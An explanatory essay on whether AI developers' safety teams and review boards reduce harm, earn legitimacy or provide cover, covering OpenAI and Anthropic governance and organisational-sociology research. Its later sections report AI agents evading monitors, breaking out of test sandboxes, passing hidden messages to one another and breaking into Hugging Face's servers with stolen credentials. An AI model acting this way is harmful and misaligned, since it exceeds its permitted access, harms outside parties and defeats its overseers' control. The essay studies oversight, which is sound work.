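# Do AI developers' internal safety teams and review boards serve safety, legitimacy or cover?

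## What safety teams, reports and review boards do AI developers have?

AI developers, the companies that build large models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, employ safety teams to find out what harm the models could do and to reduce it. Before a developer decides whether to use or release a new model, a review board may examine the evidence about it. The board is either a group of managers or a committee of the company's board of directors. Developers publish part of this work in reports on single models and in policies on what they will do as models grow more capable. Most of these practices began voluntarily, though California and the European Union now require some of the documents.

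People disagree about what purpose AI developers' safety teams and review boards serve. They may serve safety, by making harm less likely. They may serve legitimacy, by helping outsiders accept that a company is entitled to make its decisions. Or they may serve as cover, protecting a company from blame, scrutiny or regulation while its conduct stays much the same. One body can do several of these at once.

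In September 2024, OpenAI launched o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) reports that the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the company's own board, had reviewed the criteria for judging o1 fit for launch and the results of the safety tests. The announcement leaves out what the committee asked, whether any member objected, and what test result would have led it to hold the model back, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the review was thorough or a formality. To judge the review, an outsider would first need to know who sits on such bodies, what they read, and what they can stop.

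### The bodies

Safety research teams, which work closest to the models, look for ways to make a model behave as its developer intends (alignment) and to detect when it doesn't. They usually have no formal say over a release, but a review board can only ask for protections that someone has already worked out how to build.

Risk evaluation teams measure what a model can do in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking. OpenAI's was called Preparedness, and its current status is disputed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and handed its work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In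 both accounts, the work is divided by subject. This has an advantage, as TNW pointed out, because a central team can become the place where warnings get filed, while specialists inside the engineering teams work beside the people who can fix the problem. The disadvantage is that no single team is responsible for the overall verdict.

Product policy teams write the rules for what customers may do and what a model should refuse, such as OpenAI's stricter limits for users under 18. Most of the harms they deal with never reach the review boards for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework and left it to product rules and investigations of misuse.

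Some developers also have management review groups. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, in which company leaders from different departments read the test reports and make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

Some committees of the board of directors are separate from daily management, at least formally. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026, the members of Anthropic's committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on the company's stock-market filing.

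Anthropic also has a rarer kind of body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the remaining seats. The trust also advises management on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Replacing directors can change how a company behaves over some years, but it does little to affect a launch that is days away.

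Outside advisory councils are the least directly involved in decisions. Coulton (2025) reported in a short Bloomberg notice, *OpenAI*, that OpenAI would set up a Frontier Risk Council to bring experienced cyber defenders into close contact with its staff. Such a council can tell a company things it doesn't know, but nothing in the notice suggests that this one could delay a release.

### The documents

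A safety framework is a company's written policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's has three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) with two thresholds in each. In biology, for instance, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. "Critical" stands for dangers without precedent, and there the duty to have safeguards begins during development. Anthropic (2023) calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. Such policies are now common: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)

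 assesses those of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria.

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's long *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consists in large part of scores on which the new model beats the old one, but it also includes unfavorable results. Astra had become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the running notes that OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misconduct, and it got past those monitors in some adversarial tests. OpenAI made corrections to the card after publication, one of them because it had misconfigured a health evaluation.

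In a risk report, a developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose and explains why it accepts that risk. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, a risk report differs from a system card in that it also assesses overall and marginal risk and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that one company's model adds to a world where other companies' models already exist. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised as numbered claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. A critic can attack whichever claim looks weakest, which is hard to do with a table of scores.

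OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The documentation is based on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that operators in other dangerous industries have to make. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

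### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's framework sets out the steps from testing a model to making a decision about it. Astra, a model the company released on 3 September 2026, is a good example of the process.

The process starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that OpenAI sets beforehand. On 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the threshold was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored about 56%. Other results needed more interpretation. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised its score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, found that three of its four tests were above their thresholds, and treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, though it could also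 have made a less cautious choice.

Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation. A model that has crossed a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, which protections guard against it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the protections too weak and proposes other conditions. It is supposed to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

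The group's recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse it.

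The public record of Astra consists mostly of OpenAI's own statements, written as "we". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced that it had tightened its security controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. One can read this as compliance, since OpenAI named new controls and stopped the work that fell short, but OpenAI also judged whether the controls were strict enough.

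Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training. The company tied the pause to Astra and to an incident in which other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

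None of these three posts mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee, or the executive who made the decision. OpenAI may well have followed its procedure fully, but outsiders can't tell from the posts whether anyone inside the company recommended a different conclusion from the one it reached.

### The ladder of powers

Review boards with similar names can have very different powers. The weakest is the right to be informed, which is more useful if the board can demand documents than if management chooses what to show it. The Safety Advisory Group has the next strongest, the right to advise. Advice can have great influence in a company whose chief executive listens, but the chief executive still decides whether to follow it.

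Under a company's normal procedure, a body with sign-off must approve a release before it goes ahead. This power matters less if management can skip the step or find another signatory. The power to delay a release is different from sign-off. When OpenAI (2024) formed the Safety and Security Committee in May of that year, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. By September OpenAI had announced an independent committee that, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In the announcement, OpenAI did not specify who decides when the concerns have been addressed. The committee can hold a model back indefinitely if it makes that decision itself, but only temporarily if management does.

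The OpenAI board's right to reverse a decision is close to a veto, although a reversal after release cannot undo what users have already done with the model. At Anthropic, according to GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk. Either could presumably refuse. But Anthropic writes the argument for proceeding, and an argument based only on low overall risk would not trigger this requirement.

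Two further powers, to appeal above management and to publish, matter most when management rejects a body's advice. Employees of both companies can report breaches of the safety framework, and OpenAI's committee is supposed to have regular contact with the safety teams. But the duties OpenAI lists for the Safety Advisory Group do not include taking a rejected recommendation to the board. A body that can only advise, but can make its advice public, may worry management more than one with a veto it never uses. At OpenAI, the company does the publishing and may redact or summarise. Anthropic's trust gained something close to the power to publish in April 2026, when Anthropic authorised it to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

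The documents of OpenAI and Anthropic, together with press reports on Anthropic's trust, give the following picture for late 2026.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Safety and Security Committee, which can also demand reports; employees can request summaries | Long-Term Benefit Trust, through regular briefings |
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
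| Sign off | Chief executive or a designated person | Board and trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk; no signatory for other cases in the policy's change log |
| Delay | Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board | The company reserves the right to pause; no body named in the change log |
| Veto | Full board, by reversing a decision | Board or trust, by refusing approval in marginal-risk cases |
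| Appeal over management's head | Employees can report breaches; no listed route for the Safety Advisory Group | Employees can report breaches; no recipient named in the change log |
| Publish | The company; no separate right for either review board in the framework | The company; the trust can request outside review of risk reports |

The OpenAI column may change soon, because the company said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It has also written a second framework for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident) and gives the board of its Irish subsidiary a role. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public.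 It says the determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework had the group review every deployment in scope.

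## How can their effect be judged separately from the motives of their staff?

OpenAI and Anthropic give their review boards powers on paper. People who debate whether the boards make any difference often end up arguing about sincerity. Defenders vouch for the staff, and critics suspect management of wanting the boards for show. Both sides can be right about people's motives and still misjudge the boards' effect. A sincere researcher can spend years on tests that never alter a launch, and a manager who mainly wants good publicity can start a team that later prevents an accident.

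### Motive and function

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) separated people's reasons for a practice from its objective consequences and argued that the two "vary independently". A manifest function is a consequence that the participants intended and that helps some person, group or society to adapt. A latent function also helps in this way, but nobody intended or recognised it.

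Merton's best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony doesn't produce rain, but Merton suggested that it strengthens the group by bringing scattered members together. He warned against assuming that a practice which misses its stated purpose must survive through superstition, inertia or manipulation by the powerful. The same caution applies to a review board that never changes a launch. It may still give worried engineers a place to object, or make them write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken.

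A board that keeps regulators away may be very useful to a company and bad for everyone else, so a claim that the board "works" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom. Some functions also fall between Merton's two categories. Suppose a chief executive sets up a safety team to find dangerous flaws, notices two years later that it also calms legislators, and keeps paying for it partly for that reason. The calming effect was unintended but is now recognised. Because a company can discover such benefits after creating a board, they are poor evidence of why it created the board.

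Motives still help predict what staff will do in a crisis they haven't yet faced. Those who care about the risk are probably more likely to resign or speak out. But outsiders can observe a resignation or a public warning directly, and its effect depends on who listens.

### Safety, legitimacy and cover

A safety team or review board serves safety to the extent that it reduces expected harm, compared with what would happen without it. This comparison is difficult to make. If engineers would have added the same safeguard without a review board, the board gets no credit for it, however carefully it discussed the matter. If managers become careless because they assume someone else is checking, their carelessness counts against the board.

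Legitimacy is outsiders' acceptance that a company is entitled to make the decisions it makes. The standard definition, given by the sociologist of law Mark Suchman in 1995, is a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable or proper within some shared system of norms and beliefs. Legitimacy in this sense therefore depends on how an audience sees the organisation. It is also worth having, because researchers have found that it affects how organisations perform and whether they survive (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, *Organizational Legitimacy*, 2017).

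The public may trust a careless developer or distrust a careful one, so being accepted is different from deserving acceptance. Acceptance is deserved when it depends on the company's conduct, so that it would fall if the conduct got worse and outsiders found out. Some critics set a higher bar, arguing that a private company has no right to impose a risk on the public without the public's consent, however competently it measures the risk. Better safety work can't answer that objection, which is about who gets to decide whether the public takes the risk.

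Cover is protection from blame, scrutiny or regulation that a body gives a company without a matching change in the company's conduct. A usable test of whether the change matches is whether the company would keep its protection if outsiders knew exactly what the body had done. Any protection it would lose is cover. This can happen without anyone lying, because outsiders may assume that a safety board examines more than it does.

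Suppose a review board makes a developer add a filter against questions about growing dangerous viruses, and the filter stops some misuse. An outside laboratory checks the filter, and hospitals that buy the model trust the developer more, with good reason. Then a legislator asks whether the model helps hackers, which the board never examined. The developer replies that its safety board reviewed the model before launch, and the legislator drops the matter. The board has reduced harm, earned the developer some acceptance and given it cover, and the board's members may have acted in good faith throughout.

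### A worked example

Cover can reduce safety if it prevents outside rules that would have lowered the risk. The trade-off is simple enough to calculate.

Suppose outside rules would cut the risk of a serious AI accident by 5 percentage points, say from 20% to 15%, and have a 40% chance of passing. Without a safety team, the expected reduction is 40% of 5 points, or 2 points. Now suppose a company sets up a safety team that cuts the risk by 2 points directly, but also reassures legislators, so the chance of the rules passing falls to 20%. The expected reduction is then 2 points from the team plus 20% of 5 points from the rules, or 3 points in all. The team's net effect is only 1 point, because making the rules less likely to pass offsets half of its direct effect.

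If the chance of rules falls to zero, the expected reduction is 2 points with or without the team. The team then has no net effect, even though it did everything its members believe it did.

| Invented case | Direct cut in risk | Chance of outside rules | Expected cut in risk | Net effect of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety team | 0 points | 40% | 2 points | – |
| Useful team, rules less likely | 2 points | 20% | 3 points | +1 point |
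| Useful team, no chance of rules | 2 points | 0% | 2 points | 0 |
| Team that changes nothing, rules less likely | 0 points | 20% | 1 point | −1 point |
| Useful team whose findings help rules to pass | 2 points | 50% | 4.5 points | +2.5 points |

In general, a team does net good if it directly cuts risk by more than the fall it causes in the chance of rules, multiplied by how much those rules would cut risk. The strength of the rules therefore matters as much as the quality of the team. If the rules would cut risk by 15 points instead of 5, the same team, with the same effect on legislators, does net harm, because the expected reduction is 6 points without it and 5 with it. So even if two people agree on every fact about a moderately useful safety team, the one who expects weak regulation should welcome it, while the one who expects strong regulation may reasonably regret it.

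The example adds the team's effect to that of the rules, as if they dealt with separate dangers. If they overlap completely, so that the rules would achieve the team's 2 points anyway, the team in the second row is worth 0.6 of a point instead of 1. Overlap also affects whether the drop in legislators' interest is cover. Rules that would have cut the risk by 5 points cut it by only 3 more once the team has cut it by 2, so a legislator who weighs the rules against their cost has some reason to be less keen. Any further reluctance that comes from believing the team has already dealt with the whole problem is cover. How much real safety bodies affect regulation is an empirical question that can't be worked out from this example.

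### How policy and practice come apart

The company in the fourth row gets relief from regulation for a team that changes nothing. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how organisations can end up in this position without planning to. Organisations adopt offices and procedures that their society regards as proper, because an organisation without them looks negligent. Safety departments are one of the paper's examples. A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces the ban. Companies also commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, and after a failure managers can cite them to show that they acted prudently.

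These structures often clash with the daily work, and close inspection would make the clash public. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means leaving a lasting gap between formal structure and activity. They hand the work to professionals and leave them alone. They also keep goals vague and count activity instead of results. Hospitals, for example, "treat, not cure" their patients. Outsiders often accept this because taking a credential at face value is easier and more predictable than checking the work behind it.

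None of this requires fraud. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that decoupled organisations display "in no way fraudulent", and add that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. They decline to say whether such organisations serve society worse overall.

Meyer and Rowan's paper is a theory with illustrations, many from schools and hospitals, and it fits AI developers only partly. They expect the most decoupling where outsiders can't easily judge an organisation's output, and a safety team's output is hard to judge because it consists of accidents that don't happen. But they also expect such organisations to avoid measuring their own performance, whereas OpenAI published the finding that its Astra model got past the company's monitors in some adversarial tests. That is hard to reconcile with a purely ceremonial safety effort.

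Publishing test results doesn't show whether the tests help. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this problem means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policy but the activity has little to do with its intended result. They argue that this is now more common and more consequential than the familiar policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation doesn't do what its policy requires.

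An AI developer that skips a review its safety framework requires has the policy–practice problem. An auditor with access to the records could find it by comparing dates and signatures. A developer that runs every required test has the means–ends problem if the tests don't measure what makes an attack likely. OpenAI's 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, for instance, are a reasonable but indirect measure of a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Such a developer would pass a compliance audit. Finding the gap requires knowing how test scores relate to harm, which no one has measured well because serious harm from AI models is too rare.

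Bromley and Powell list three consequences of means–ends decoupling: internal structures grow more complex, organisations reform themselves perpetually, and resources drift away from the core goal. AI developers show something like the first two. Anthropic has revised its framework several times, and OpenAI now has two frameworks. But companies learning quickly about a new danger would also revise their policies often, so frequent revision is weak evidence of decoupling unless one checks whether the new version ties safeguards to harm more closely than the old one.

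The gap can also open for different reasons in different companies. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with insiders and outsiders, and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways. When local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A developer whose policy team promises one thing while its product teams, under a deadline, each do another could reach the same result as a developer that planned to deceive.

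Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, apply the idea to companies that work with generative AI, using interviews and a survey of product managers. They hold that ethics washing is the failure to turn a principle into regular practice, so no practice counts as ethics washing in itself. Some practices lend themselves to it more than others, because principles are easy to write, while internal audits are hard and correspondingly rare. Drawing on earlier research, they add that closing the gap between principle and practice usually takes either outside pressure, such as regulation or audits, or commitment from top management. If that is right, a safety body that reduces outside pressure weakens one of the two forces that would make it act on its principles.

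### When outsiders take the symbol for the substance

Decoupling explains why an organisation might keep an ineffective body, but cover also needs an audience that accepts it. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, spent decades studying one such audience, American judges in workplace discrimination cases. The civil rights laws of the 1960s were vague about what employers had to do, so employers created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special offices. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these structures came to symbolise compliance, first within organisations and later among judges. They call this process legal endogeneity, because organisations come to shape the meaning of the law that regulates them. Edelman sets out the full theory in her book *Working Law* (2016). As *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises it, organisations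 produce practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how judges' deference to employers' compliance structures, such as harassment policies, relates to the outcome of cases. They drew a random sample of 1,024 opinions by federal district and circuit courts from 1965 to 1999, and trained law students to record how judges treated 45 kinds of structure. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge took a structure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously checking whether it worked. In a case from 2000, an employee accused her immediate supervisor of harassment. The employer's policy required her to report the harassment to that same supervisor and didn't protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer,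 remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

Each structure that a judge accepted in this way was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was nearly as large when a judge deferred as when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, and judges deferred almost twice as often as they examined one and approved it. In the district courts, the share of opinions with at least one instance of deference rose from between 20% and 30% in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999.

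Judges who had already decided for the employer might have cited the policy afterwards as a respectable reason, and Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't rule this out. Several results make it unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held in rulings before trial in which judges must not draw inferences against the employee. The study recorded whether judges checked the structures but didn't measure how well the structures worked, and this limitation matters more for AI. Some of the employers who won may have had good policies and treated their staff fairly.

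Some such structures do have an effect. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreements with concrete goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers when someone held the employer to account. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. Judges could tell effective structures from ineffective ones when they examined them. In a 1986 case, an employer defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing a rule against employing relatives. The court found that the employer had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and the woman won.

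Courts judging discrimination and regulators judging AI risk face different evidence, so the effect won't be the same size, but the mechanism may be the same. Intent to discriminate and the probability of a catastrophe are both hard to observe, so it is tempting to judge a visible procedure instead. A regulator who asks only whether a developer has a safety framework makes the same mistake as the judge who thought any reasonable policy was enough.

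### Washing, and talk that binds

Critics of the technology industry call the symbolic use of ethics "ethics washing". Ben Green, introducing the essays in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), defines it as adopting the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. Safetywashing, the equivalent for safety, means presenting a company or product as safer than the evidence supports. Outsiders can apply the definition of safetywashing by comparing a statement with the evidence, without having to guess what anyone was committed to.

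In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, from the same collection, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agrees with much of the charge of ethics washing. Companies fund their ethics boards and in-house philosophers, set their mandates and can dismiss them, so these bodies mostly adjust policies within an existing business model. She attributes IBM's 2020 decision to stop offering general facial recognition software to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not to the company's internal ethics process. But she rejects what she calls ethics bashing, the habit of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse the word. Calling a corporate ethics board a sham is a moral argument, and making it well takes moral reasoning. Similarly, if a safety review board changes nothing, that is a reason to distrust the board, but not to think that testing models for dangerous abilities is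 pointless.

Bietti also sets motives aside, because many people join ethics boards hoping to do good, so their intentions reveal little. She asks instead whether the body may question what the employer wants. If a team can correct a facial recognition system's errors on black faces but can't ask whether the police should use the system at all, its members' good faith doesn't remove that limit. Even a body that does some good can create what Bietti calls a "legitimacy buffer" around conduct that deserves scrutiny. For example, she argues that Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on disputed posts, may improve those decisions while drawing attention away from the algorithms that choose what people see.

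She goes too far in claiming that a body under company control can't have benefiting society as its primary function. A filter that stops a poisoning benefits the public regardless of who paid for it or why. Internal bodies also don't always reduce pressure for regulation. In her own material, the ethics board of Axon, which supplies technology to police forces, acknowledged that facial recognition needed public oversight. This is the case described in the last row of the table, where a company's own experts make outside rules more likely.

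Another reply to the charge of washing is that talk can change a company's later conduct, even if the company does not yet do what it says. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that communication is a form of action and that a gap between a company's words and its deeds can stimulate improvement. Employees can quote a public promise in meetings, and journalists can measure the company against it. On this view, demanding that companies announce only what they already do would remove a useful source of pressure.

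Meyer and Rowan also support this conclusion. They observe that an organisation that promises reform implies that its proper structure lies in the future, which makes its present structure look illegitimate. When OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration in September 2026, it gave critics a reason to ask why it was training models without them.

The argument depends on someone remembering the promise and being able to impose consequences on the company for breaking it. It also depends on the promise staying the same, but developers write their own frameworks and can change them. OpenAI's removal of political persuasion from its framework in 2025 may have been sensible, but nobody could then use that framework to hold the company to its earlier commitment. Aspirational talk is therefore most likely to bind a company when, unlike a statement that safety is a priority, it makes a commitment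 that has a date, can be measured and would be damaging for the company to weaken.

### What an observer would see

If the three functions (safety, legitimacy and cover) differ in their effects, they should leave different evidence. The table lists what an outsider with reasonable access would expect to find.

| Where to look | If the body reduces harm | If acceptance is earned | If the body provides cover |
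|---|---|---|---|
| Launch plans after a worrying test result | The company delays, adds a safeguard or narrows the release | The company also explains the change in terms that others can check | The plans stay the same and the wording around them changes |
| Bad news | It reaches people who can act on it, perhaps only inside the company | The company publishes it even when it is embarrassing | It comes out late, in vague terms, or through a leak |
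| Outside inspection | Inspectors find safeguards that work | Trust survives the inspectors' report | The company resists inspection, or trust falls after it |
| Trust when conduct gets worse | No clear prediction | It falls | It stays where it was |
| Arguments against regulation | No clear prediction | The company cites specific results | The company cites the body's existence |
| After the company closes the body | Safeguards weaken or problems go unnoticed | Informed outsiders can say what they have lost | Conduct stays the same and criticism grows |

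One body can produce entries in every column, as in the virus filter case, so the table can't sort boards into good and bad ones. It is more useful for judging a single decision or danger. Some entries also have innocent explanations. A company may keep a result secret because publishing it would help attackers, or resist an inspector because the inspector is incompetent.

The rows differ in how strong their evidence can be. Accidents are rare, so an outsider will mostly have to look for changes in a company's conduct and then judge whether they make harm less likely. Closing a team or board is the closest thing to a test of what happens without it, but companies usually make other changes at the same time. If OpenAI did break up its Preparedness team in July 2026, which it denies, the staff who took over the work may be preserving most of the team's effect, or the loss may take years to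 show.

### The board that never says no

A review board's record of refusals seems to be decisive evidence of its effect. If a board with a veto has approved every model it has reviewed, critics will call it a rubber stamp, and they may be right. Its members may lack information, fear for their positions, or know that management would overrule them.

But a powerful board can also have a record of no refusals. Engineers who expect the board to reject a model with a weak biology filter will strengthen the filter before they submit the model. Managers may quietly drop a product they know would fail review. The more predictable and feared the board is, the fewer refusals it will need to issue, and a perfectly effective one might issue none. It is also possible that none of the models so far was dangerous enough to refuse.

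A board's record of approvals can prove little about its power. Suppose, for illustration, that a powerless board never refuses a model and a strong board refuses one in ten. The strong board would still approve ten in a row about 35% of the time. Ten straight approvals should therefore roughly triple an observer's odds that the board is powerless, which is a real shift but far from proof. If engineers fix so much in advance that a strong board refuses only one model in a hundred, it would approve ten in a row about 90% of the time, and the observer would learn almost nothing from the record.

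Records from before the review can help distinguish a board that influences staff through anticipation from one that is powerless. If staff anticipate the board's reaction, drafts, schedules and messages should show that they added safeguards between the first test and the final submission, postponed launches before anyone asked them to, and gave the board's likely reaction as their reason. If the board is powerless, the model submitted for review should be much the same as the one the product team wanted to launch. Outsiders rarely see such records, though an auditor or a court could demand them.

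Staff who know which test results would lead the board to refuse approval may improve the model, or they may choose tests it is likely to pass. The board sees a clean report in both cases, so an auditor needs to know who chose the tests and whether anyone ran others and left them out.

A refusal can also be misleading. A company may let its board block a minor product that few people inside wanted, then cite the episode for years as proof of the board's independence. A refusal is much stronger evidence when it blocks something the company badly wanted, such as a launch ahead of a competitor.

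## When has internal review delayed or stopped an AI model?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October because the model had done badly in the company's own alignment tests. This is one of the closest public cases to a review blocking something a company wanted. But over the summer, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI had already paused some training and held back an earlier model. Those events suggest other explanations for the cancellation.

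### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company had switched off the usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do. The models worked as agents, using tools and taking many steps on their own, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network.

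The agents found flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to exchange messages, at first by leaving files there and later by writing in folder names. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents were stuck on them and looked for the answers at Hugging Face. Between 10 and 13 July they used login credentials they had found online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories.

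OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, a security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI closed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

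Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, after another alert, and then blocked the test. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, an internal research model it had never intended to release.

OpenAI did not mention a review board in its account of the June decision. On 26 August, the company was still working on clearer rules about who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it.

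### The two-week pause

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and moved staff to security and alignment work. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

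OpenAI has not published the total cost, but it wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also now runs automated checks on its agents' reasoning and actions, a more lasting expense that adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the work being checked. It won't bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

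The break-in explains the pause better than any review board does. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Part of the pause was also unavoidable, because OpenAI had to rebuild a research cluster after the agents took administrator control of it. In August the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson said that Astra was late partly because OpenAI had paused everything after the break-in (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

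The board's Safety and Security Committee was involved, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee proposed the pause, ordered it or approved its end. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July, it said it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls that would slow research. Three days later, with other AI executives demanding details, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the investigation.

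Outside reviewers couldn't fill this gap. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to analyse the breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the June advice to let the run continue and the decision to pause training.

In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

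For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either this alert ranked lower or the staff missed the deadline. Even so, the on-call staff stopped the September run within hours, five days before OpenAI told the public. In June they had let a run continue after tracing an alert to it. The monitoring system and the on-call staff seem to deserve the credit, since OpenAI's account again gives no role to a review board.

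### Astra and the Critical rating

Internal review more plausibly caused the delay of GPT-6 Astra, because the framework's rule on halting development at the Critical level predates the model. OpenAI reached its preliminary finding on Astra's cyber capabilities on 6 August, after a few days of tests.

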